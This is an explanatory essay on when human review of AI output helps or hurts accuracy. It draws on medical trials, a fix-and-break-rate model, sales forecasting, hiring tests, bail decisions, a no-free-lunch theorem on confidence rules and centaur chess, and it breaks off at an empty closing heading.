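# When human review makes AI output worse: evidence from chess, medicine and exams

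## What is compared: people alone, AI alone, and people reviewing AI

Organisations that use artificial intelligence for serious work often keep a human in the loop, meaning a reviewer who must see, edit or approve the AI's output before anyone uses it. The reviewer might be a physician checking a suggested diagnosis or a manager checking a drafted report. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for difficult outpatient cases. The physicians did better when they could consult GPT-5.4, OpenAI's language model, than when they had no AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone.

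A hospital manager could take this as a reason to buy the model or to wonder what the physician adds. Both readings fit the data, and which one matters depends on what the hospital does now.

### Three conditions, two baselines

To find out what a reviewer contributes, researchers have to score three conditions on the same tasks: the human alone, the human with AI, and AI alone, meaning the system's answer is used unchanged. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, distinguishes two comparisons of these scores. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone, and synergy means that the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Technical papers often call synergy "complementarity", as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*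 (2026) does.

Suppose a translator scores 70 out of 100 on a set of documents, a translation program scores 90, and the translator working with the program scores 80. Augmentation is the pair's score minus the human's, here 80 − 70 = +10. Synergy is the pair's score minus the better of the two solo scores, here 80 − 90 = −10, and a result below zero is called negative synergy. An employer would therefore gain ten points by giving the program to translators who had worked unaided, but lose ten by hiring a translator to review program output that it already publishes unedited.

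Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the same pattern. People from one participant pool used the same interface on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The AI improved people's accuracy more on the reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points), but people with the AI beat the AI alone only on the birds. Anyone who saw only the gains over people alone would therefore have ranked the two results the wrong way round.

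Synergy occurs with language models too. In the stock-ordering experiment of *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), human-AI teams averaged 0.534 on the study's performance measure, about 10% higher than the 0.484 averaged by the better of the two other conditions. However, the "human-only" participants already had a recommendation from a conventional ordering algorithm, as did the language model.

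Many studies leave out AI alone, often because their research question does not require it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a pilot with 500 participants to learn how much AI raises individuals' productivity at work tasks, which only requires comparing people who are given a language model with people who are not. In other settings, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, so the AI-alone score describes an option that nobody may use. History probably explains some of the omission too. According to *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, early research on decision aids focused on people who followed a faulty machine. Few people would propose using a machine unsupervised when it performs worse than a person. Once it outperforms experts, the article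 argues, researchers must compare the team with the machine as well as with the person.

Trials that include an AI-alone score may still lack one of the other two conditions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the common comparisons in clinical trials: physicians against models, physicians with a model against physicians without one, and models alone against models with physicians. Each comparison omits one of the three conditions. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro observes that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and the article recommends randomised experiments across all three conditions to correct this.

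### Four jobs under one name

"Human in the loop" covers at least four different jobs, and a result about one of them need not hold for the rest.

In the trial by Wu and colleagues, each physician read a case, could ask an AI for advice in a chat window, and then wrote a plan from scratch. Not everyone opened the window, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Nobody gave the physicians a finished AI plan to correct, so the trial, though relevant, is not direct evidence about correcting one.

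*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes much closer to testing how people edit an AI's draft. g-AMIE, an AI system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, used text chat to interview actors playing patients. It then drafted a clinical note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed these drafts and edited them as they saw fit, and independent physicians rated the notes before and after the edits.

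The same overseeing physicians also decided whether the message should go to the patient or the case needed a follow-up consultation. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. A reviewer who only approves or rejects answers cannot make their wording worse, but can hold back a good answer or let a bad one through. An average quality score for the drafts does not measure either error.

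The remaining job is to settle disagreements. The person and the AI answer separately, and a person or a rule chooses between their answers when they differ. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a rule chose based on how confident each side was. People alone got 49.9% of the questions right, the AI alone 68.9%, and the combination 69.3%. The combination beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points, but that meets the definition of synergy. The people never saw the AI's answers, so they could not edit or ignore them.

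The job also affects how easily researchers can obtain an AI-alone score. If participants edit an AI draft, researchers can score the original draft. But if participants ask the AI for advice, there is no draft to score, so researchers have to run the model separately and choose the prompts themselves. Well-chosen prompts can make the model look stronger than it was when participants used it.

### Where the points go missing

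The translator who scored 80 with a program capable of 90 may have got a weaker answer out of it than its testers did. Researchers call this the elicitation gap, meaning the difference between what a model produces when they prompt it and what it produces when study participants do. Or the translator may have set aside a good answer, which is under-reliance. Or the translator may have started from a good draft and made it worse by rewriting it. Only this last case is editing in the strict sense, and we can't tell from the two scores alone which of the three happened.

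In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios they might face at home and asked which conditions might be responsible and how urgently to seek care. When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to three language models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants described the scenario to the same models in their own words, a relevant condition came up in between 65.7% and 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the advice reached the participant, and by at least another 34 afterwards.

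The earlier loss is an elicitation gap, and some of its causes are ordinary. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also contributed. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

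The later loss seems to have come at least as much from participants failing to recognise good advice among bad as from their rejecting it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. A longer list is more likely to contain a right answer, so some of the fall would have occurred even if participants had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A control group, mostly using internet searches or their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models, so AI assistance does not always improve people's answers. All three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details.

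The g-AMIE experiment is the better guide to rewriting because the raters could compare each note with its own earlier version. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* covers 60 scenarios. The physicians' edits improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in 4 scenarios (6.7%) and reduced it in 13 (21.7%). The physicians also edited notes by human clinicians, without knowing which notes were whose, and those edits tended to improve the diagnoses. The human notes had more room for improvement, since their leading diagnosis was correct in 53.3% of scenarios for early-career physicians and 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 81.7% for g-AMIE.

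This is very direct evidence that editing can do harm, though mainly to diagnosis, since the effect on management plans was smaller. Many of the edits also shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, for instance by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis. A busy colleague might well prefer the shorter version, even if a rater gives it a lower score.

Most headline results combine these losses. Wu and colleagues found many appropriate recommendations in the chat transcripts that the physicians left out of their plans, so under-reliance certainly contributed. If the physicians had added every recommendation the AI gave them, they would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. But a couple of chat messages may draw less from a model than a prompt asking for a complete plan, so this comparison may understate what GPT-5.4 can do. The headline gap between the assisted physicians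 and the leading models doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

### Random assignment and grading

A randomised trial assigns AI access by chance, so the groups are alike on average in skill, diligence and fondness for computers, and researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. Wu and colleagues used a crossover version, in which every physician worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, in varying order. When the researchers regrouped the answers by whether the physician had actually used AI, the advantage of using it grew. They rightly treat this larger figure as exploratory, because a physician's skill or the difficulty of a case may influence who chooses to use AI.

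Randomisation helps less with the comparison to AI alone, because a study can't randomly assign physicians to that group. The comparison is fair only if the model gets the same cases as the people and its answers are marked the same way.

In blind grading, the graders do not know which condition produced an answer, so their opinion of AI cannot easily affect the score. In the trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, blinded reviewers scored physicians' reasoning against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The g-AMIE researchers also blinded the overseeing physicians, who did not know whether an AI or a clinician had written a note. This makes dislike of machines a poor explanation for the harmful edits, although the AI's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians', and an attentive reader might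 have guessed which were which.

The grading standard matters as much. Xu and colleagues mostly used questions with a known right answer, so a score is the share of questions that a person or model got right, and graders' taste has little effect. But "alone" does not mean a single attempt by one person or model. The 49.9% for people alone comes from a majority vote among several participants per question, whereas individuals averaged 43.5%. The AI's answer was likewise the most common among 20 attempts.

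A treatment plan or a business report has no single right answer, so researchers rely on expert judgement. Some ask experts for an overall grade, as Merali (2025) did in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a trial of 13 language models. Others have experts decide in advance what counts, as Wu and colleagues did. In their study, physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale, and a plan lost marks for leaving out an action rated 7 or higher or for including one rated 3 or lower. Software built on language models then matched each plan to the ratings. Agreement between the software and the physicians was about as close as agreement among the physicians themselves (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

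However, the software often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Physicians are used to writing briefly for colleagues who can fill in the obvious, while language models tend to write everything down. Some of the gap between physicians and models may therefore reflect what the physicians wrote down more than what they knew. Wu and colleagues told both people and models to be comprehensive, which reduces the problem but probably does not remove it.

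## How correcting a strong system can lower its accuracy

When every answer is either right or wrong, a reviewer can change an AI's score only by correcting wrong answers or spoiling right ones. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. A reviewer who raised a weak system's score can therefore lower a strong one's while being just as careful.

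### Fixes and breaks

The AI's accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases it gets right alone. The fix rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer turns into right ones. The break rate, *b*, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer turns into wrong ones.

The AI starts with a share *a* of right answers. The reviewer spoils a fraction *b* of them, which leaves *a* − *ab*. The AI also starts with a share 1 − *a* of wrong answers, and the reviewer rescues a fraction *f* of those, which adds (1 − *a*)*f*. Together:

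reviewed accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

Review helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*.

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors (*f* = 0.5) and spoils one right answer in twenty (*b* = 0.05). Over 1,000 cases, the same reviewer has very different effects on three systems:

| AI alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 81.5% |
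| 90% | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 94.1% |

With the 70% system, 150 of the 185 changes that affect the score are improvements, compared with only 10 of 59 with the 98% system. Someone who learned to trust their own corrections on the weaker system had good reason to, but would need to unlearn the habit after switching to the stronger one.

Gains equal losses when the break rate is *b* = (1 − *a*)*f*/*a*. For a reviewer who fixes half of the errors, this is about 5.6% with the 90% system and about 1% with the 98% system. The reviewer must therefore leave about 99 in every 100 right answers unchanged to improve the 98% system. For a reviewer with fixed rates, the break-even AI accuracy is *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 90.9% if the reviewer fixes half of the errors and breaks 5% of the right answers. This reviewer lowers the accuracy of any AI above that level,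 and would reduce a perfect AI's accuracy to 95%.

The formula is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any batch of right-or-wrong answers once someone has counted the fixes and breaks. But the table uses the same *f* and *b* for a weak AI and a strong one, which is doubtful. A strong system's remaining errors are probably the hard ones, so *f* may well fall. People may also override the system less as they come to trust it, which would lower *b* but also let more errors through. Only measurement can show which effect is larger.

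The formula also gives every error the same weight. With the 98% system, the reviewer removes 10 errors and adds 49, but the review could still be worthwhile if the removed errors were on average five times as serious as the added ones. A missed cancer might be that much worse than an unnecessary scan. The reviewer's time would count against the review.

### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about this long before language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction of people's behaviour, in which an expert weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table turns the information into a probability. According to Grove and Meehl, about 20 comparisons existed when the book came out, and the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in every one. In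 a 1996 preface, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that there were now 136 studies and that no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

These studies compare the expert with the formula, but a reviewer has both the formula's answer and their own judgement. Meehl gave the classic argument for letting a reviewer overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The 90% estimate no longer holds, because the injury will keep the professor at home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

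A reviewer who intervened only in broken-leg cases would rarely spoil a right answer, and could help even a very strong system. Suppose this reviewer fixes one in ten of the errors made by a system that is 98% accurate, and breaks one in a thousand of its right answers. Accuracy rises to 98.1%. The more vigilant reviewer in the table fixed five times as many errors but lowered the same system's accuracy to 94.1%.

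A hunch can feel as decisive as news of a broken leg, so Meehl's exception leaves open how often people who overrule a formula actually know something it leaves out. Companies and courts have kept records that help answer this question.

### Sales forecasts

The evidence from sales forecasting is fairly favourable to human overrides. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At each company, software predicted demand for a product and staff then adjusted the figure, ostensibly to allow for exceptional circumstances. An upcoming promotion that is missing from the software's data is a good commercial equivalent of a broken leg. Since a forecast is rarely exactly right, the researchers could not count fixes and breaks, so they compared how far the original and adjusted figures were from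 actual sales. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier article on the four companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) reported that average error in those three fell by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments produced most of the improvement. They suggest that people tend to make large adjustments only when they have reliable information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong.

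The forecasters made many small adjustments, which achieved little and sometimes did damage. At the food manufacturer, staff altered 91% of the software's forecasts. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early and fewer once they tire. This is only an anecdote, but it fits poorly with the idea that people intervene when they have special knowledge. Some of the adjustments seemed meant to show that the forecasters were still doing their job. The In-Mind article likewise lists the need to feel useful first among its reasons why people spoil good AI output.

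The direction of the adjustments also affected accuracy. In more than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies, sales came in below the software's original figure, so the forecast should have been lowered. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have raised the improvement from 3.6 points to over 20. They accept that most companies could not realistically adopt such a ban, since promotions do raise sales. Still, the staff seem to have had useful information and lost most of its value through optimism.

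At the fourth company, a retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the adjusted figures were scored as sales forecasts. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock would keep the shelves from running empty, which is deliberately more than they expected to sell.

The software in this study was also weaker than it needed to be. Some forecasters fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of sales, so the methods had little chance of detecting a seasonal pattern. A weak starting forecast gives people more to fix, so the modest gains in these companies might not carry over to a better system.

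### Hiring tests

Managers who overruled a hiring test did worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm rated each green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whoever they preferred.

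The main measure of success was how long recruits stayed. This mattered a great deal to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several of those weeks spent in paid training. The test clearly carried some information, since introducing it lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour while passing over someone with a better one. Their data on hiring with the test covered 445 managers and 91,000 recruits, and on average managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate, recruits stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time, even when the comparison was between managers who worked at the same location and chose from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those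 who made more of them should have ended up with better recruits.

The managers who made many exceptions do not seem to have done so because their greens were unusually weak. When a manager passed over greens and the firm hired them in a later month, they stayed about 14% longer than the reds who had gone ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows who had gone ahead of them, though this estimate is noisy. The managers also do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster work. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

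No firm in the study hired strictly by the test's colour ratings, so there is no equivalent of an AI-alone score. The results suggest that managers who often overruled the test would have done better to overrule it less, but not that never overruling it would be best. The researchers also could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. The pattern persisted when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, so this explanation is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that some managers may well have had valuable private information, but the study does not identify them.

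### Bail judges

The courts provide a closer comparison with the algorithm alone, and a minority of judges did override it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6, based on factors such as age and previous arrests, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

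The law in this city gives bail judges the unusually narrow aim of releasing most defendants while limiting misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new offence. Comparing judges only on their defendants' misconduct rates would still be unfair, because a strict judge could have a low rate just by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

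Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behavior of the defendants they released was close to that of the whole group. The researchers fitted a line through the results of all the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the missing outcomes.

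On these estimates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, although the 69% figure has a wide margin of error. Misconduct among the defendants the judges released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The judges therefore seem to have released defendants who were slightly riskier than average.

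The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's own measures, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for serious violence, they became more likely to detain other people who posed little risk.

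A court would struggle to pick out the good judges in advance and restrict only the rest. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who the good judges were, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. Past performance was more informative. Judges' results in the earlier half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the later half, after allowing for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But even with hundreds of cases per judge, the individual estimates were mostly too imprecise to show reliably who was good.

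Having a different goal, as the retailer's forecasters may have had, does not seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues tried other definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offence by its cost to society, and still found that about 90% of judges did worse. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the result either, since the more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities. A better objection is that these judges had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants properly might find more facts that the algorithm lacks and that justify overruling it.

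### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that letting whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, decide can fail even when the confidence of both accurately reflects their chance of being right. This natural remedy for people overriding too freely is therefore not guaranteed to work.

The analysis covers yes-or-no questions on which each party states a probability. A party is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, 90% of the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. Assuming that both parties are calibrated is generous, because few people are. A collaboration rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for instance by averaging them or by following the one further from 50%.

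The method in their proof yields a small example. A radiologist and an AI each assess 64 patients, and a rule follows whichever is more confident. Half of the patients look like this:

| Patients | Truth | Radiologist's chance of illness | AI's chance of illness | Answer from the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ill | 100% | 90% | Ill (right) |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | Ill (right) |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 90% | Ill (wrong) |

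The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. The radiologist gives five patients a 40% chance of being ill, and two of them are. The AI gives thirty patients a 90% chance, and 27 of them are ill. Working alone, the radiologist would call all five healthy and get two wrong, while the AI would call all thirty ill and get three wrong. The rule also gets three wrong.

If the other 32 patients are the same with the roles swapped, the radiologist and the AI each get 59 of all 64 right. The rule gets 58 right, as does averaging the two probabilities, so both ways of combining these equally accurate predictors do worse than either predictor alone.

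This happens because calibration describes the AI's record and the radiologist's record separately. The outcome the AI rates at 90% occurs in 27 of those 30 cases, but in none of the cases where the radiologist said 40%. Someone who knows how reliable the AI is overall still doesn't know how reliable it is when the radiologist disagrees, which is the only time an override matters.

The theorem extends this to every fixed rule of the same kind. A rule guaranteed never to score below the *less* accurate party, whatever the situation, must in effect always follow the same party. This is a weak guarantee, since the rule does not have to beat either party. The only real exception is a calibrated prediction of 0% or 100%, which is never wrong and so is always safe to follow. A prediction of 95% is not certain enough. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party normally decide and the other overrule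 only obvious mistakes, which is very close to Meehl's broken leg.

The theorem shows that each such rule fails in some possible situation, but not how common those situations are, so it does not rule out people and AI doing better together. A confidence rule can still come out ahead in practice, as it did by 0.4 points for Xu and colleagues. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by the share of right answers, and does not obviously extend to questions with more options. If the score is instead the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

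Knowing how the two sets of errors relate can also get round the theorem. A majority vote among several equally accurate people beats any one of them if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. But nobody can guarantee that a person's errors are independent of an AI's, because the two may rely on much the same evidence. Keeping records is more practical. In the example, a hospital that kept both sets of predictions alongside the eventual diagnoses would find that whenever one party said 40% and the other 90%, the patient was healthy. Adding this to its rule would let it get all 64 right.

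## Chess: how the human partner's contribution shrank as engines improved

For about twenty years, chess players have worked with programs stronger than themselves, called engines. A centaur is a human who chooses moves with an engine's help. In early tournaments, centaurs tended to beat engines playing alone. Their advantage shrank as engines improved and is now too small to measure from tournament results.

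### Advanced Chess and freestyle

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, proposed pairing human players with computers after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (New York Review of Books, 2010), he recalls wanting to combine the best of human and machine play. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each played with a computer beside them, a format they called Advanced Chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Because both men had an engine, the match gives some evidence of how engines narrow the gap between players, but it didn't test whether a person improves an engine's play.

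In 2005 the website Playchess ran a freestyle chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several groups of grandmasters entered with several machines each, but two American amateurs using three computers won. Kasparov concluded that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more surprising that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He used "process" to mean the amateurs' skill at getting their engines to look very deeply into the right positions.

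This is a lot to conclude from one tournament. Kasparov inferred that the winners had a better process from the fact that they won, but nobody had tested this by giving the same players the same computers and varying only their process. The next event suggests a different factor, the chess computer or software a team had. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the winning team ran Hydra, a machine with many processors built for chess. Second place went to Vasik Rajlich, who had written his own engine, Rybka.

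The idea that centaurs did not need to be great chess players has better support. In a 2022 analysis discussed in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared people's results in human tournaments with the same people's results as centaurs and found no correspondence.

Eight freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that the results favoured centaurs, despite occasional spectacular successes by engines. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, has long promoted freestyle chess, so he has some stake in that conclusion. He adds that the centaurs' advantage was larger in round-robin events, where they could prepare for opponents, than in events where pairings were announced at short notice.

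### What the centaurs did

Part of the human partner's job in centaur chess was choosing among engines. Players at the 2014 tournament typically valued Stockfish for its depth of calculation, Houdini for its evaluation of positions and Komodo for its handling of endgames. When the engines recommended different moves, or rated several moves as equal, the human had to choose which to play.

Centaurs also chose openings to suit their opponents. An engine playing automatically is predictable in the opening because it takes its first moves from a prepared file called an opening book. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014) describes how Alcala, a Philippine player, prepared for an automatic opponent called Akhtar after seeing another centaur beat its French Defence. He chose a line that he thought gave better winning chances against an engine.

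The human partner's most interesting work was directing the analysis. An engine spends less time searching continuations that look bad early on. A person can play through a neglected line and have the engine search again from there. Nickel gives an example from 2014 in which Black missed a winning queen check. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit became clear only about ten moves later. From the original position, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check. Houdini took 80 minutes to rank it first, and still evaluated the position as almost even. When someone entered the first few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

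The player with Black, himself a centaur, had trusted evaluations close to zero from several engines and gone for an endgame. The example therefore shows a contribution that a human partner could make but did not make in this game.

All this took time, and in 2014 each freestyle player had only 90 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move. Nickel notes that centaurs used more time than engines did, because they had to operate the software as well as think. An engine playing alone also analyses throughout its opponent's turn, and can reply immediately if the opponent makes the expected move.

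### Regan's measurements

Tournament results depend on luck and on the opposition. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead. He had Stockfish 4 examine the positions from the games to a fixed depth. Stockfish 4 was newer and stronger than any engine the freestyle players of 2005–2008 had used.

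He measured how often a player's move matched Stockfish's first choice, and the average error, meaning how much worse the chosen move was than the best one by Stockfish's evaluation. He also calculated a version of this error scaled to the state of the game, because people make larger errors when they are already well ahead or behind.

Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years, excluding any with fewer than 100 moves. If the groups had been equally good, freestyle would have filled about half of any list of the best performances. It filled 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by matching moves, but slightly less than half when they were ranked by either kind of error.

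The two results are compatible, because a player can find the best move more often and still lose more ground on the remaining moves. The time limits may matter too. The engines' good error scores came mainly from one series of matches, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. Many of the centaurs had less time, because the freestyle events allowed between 60 and 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move.

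Judging moves with an engine has an obvious weakness, because the engine's own choice always counts as best. Regan used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study but replaced it because many freestyle teams had used Rybka themselves. Stockfish 4 also spent under 20 seconds on most moves, far less than the players did. Regan argues that it can still measure the average quality of play over many moves, which seems reasonable. His results suggest that the best centaurs of 2005–2008 were about level with the best engines, and ahead on one of three measures.

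### The tournaments of 2014 and 2017

A human-led team won the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants each played 29 games. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that the winners, English player Anson Williams and his helpers, scored 20.5 points, ahead of Alcala with 19.5.

By Nickel's count after 18 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against unaided engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, scoring 55.7% of the points. The centaurs were ahead, but their lead could be due to chance. If each of the 37 decisive games had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

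Most of the centaurs' lead came from games in which they had White and so moved first. They scored about 65% in those games, whereas the engines scored about 56% with White. Nickel concludes that the human advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished if the opening gave no edge. Hardware also mattered. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on very powerful machines, and against centaurs it won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 22.

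Three years later even this lead had more or less gone. The 2017 Ultimate Challenge offered $20,000 in prizes, and Juan Molina, a Spanish freestyle player who posts as Ozymandias, kept a table of results in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 games each, two entrants called Zor and Soloman led with 11.5 points, and neither was tagged as a centaur. The best centaurs had 11. Molina confirmed in a later thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, that Soloman had tied for first place.

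So unaided engines probably did tie for first, though they led by only half a point and the tags were unreliable. Molina found eight players whose tag was wrong in at least one game. He also thought Soloman was lucky, and ranked its performance only 17th after adjusting for the strength of its opponents and correcting some results.

In Molina's table, the entries tagged as centaurs together scored 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49.3%. The apparent lack of an advantage may be due to differences between the entrants and between their computers. Thomas Zipproth, who builds opening books for engines, pointed out elsewhere in the *$20,000 ICUC* thread that some of the weakest entrants played mostly as centaurs. Molina still believed that a centaur played slightly better than an engine, but by so little that choosing to be one was a matter of style.

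### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

Hardly anyone wins at correspondence chess any more, even though players send in their moves over months or years and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines freely. This suggests that time pressure is not the main obstacle for centaurs.

Players drew 75.0% of the games in the 25th world correspondence championship final and 93.4% in the 30th, according to the Correspondence Chess League of America. The rate seems to fall after that, to 89.0% in the 31st and 87.5% in the 32nd, but a single player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. The other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other (96.7%). A poster in the US Chess Federation forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* ran a couple of that player's lost games through Stockfish and found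 the final positions even, so his losses may have had little to do with how well he played.

The 33rd final went much the same way. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 finished games in November 2023, all drawn. Nine wins followed within a month, apparently because a finalist had died. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), written for the federation's congress, gives the latest figures. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by 23 August 2026 54% of its games had finished, all drawn. Players can agree a draw early in a quiet game, so the unfinished games may still produce a few wins.

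The humans could still be contributing something useful despite these numbers. If both sides play well enough to draw, improving on the engine's move still earns only half a point, so the improvement doesn't change the score.

The draws also make small differences slow to detect. Nickel's 96 games between centaurs and engines in 2014 produced 37 decisive results, and even those did not show which side was stronger. If 97% of games are drawn, collecting 37 decisive results takes more than 1,200 games, or about nine world championship finals. Even then, the results would compare centaurs only with each other, because everyone in a correspondence final is a centaur.

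The main engine championship gets round this problem by starting its games from risky, unbalanced openings, which lead to more wins, as The Spectator explained in 2022. Organisers could start games between centaurs and engines from such positions, give both sides the same engine and hardware, and have each side play both colours. None of the tournaments described here did this, so chess has no clean AI-alone score to compare with the centaur's.

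### No help and actual harm

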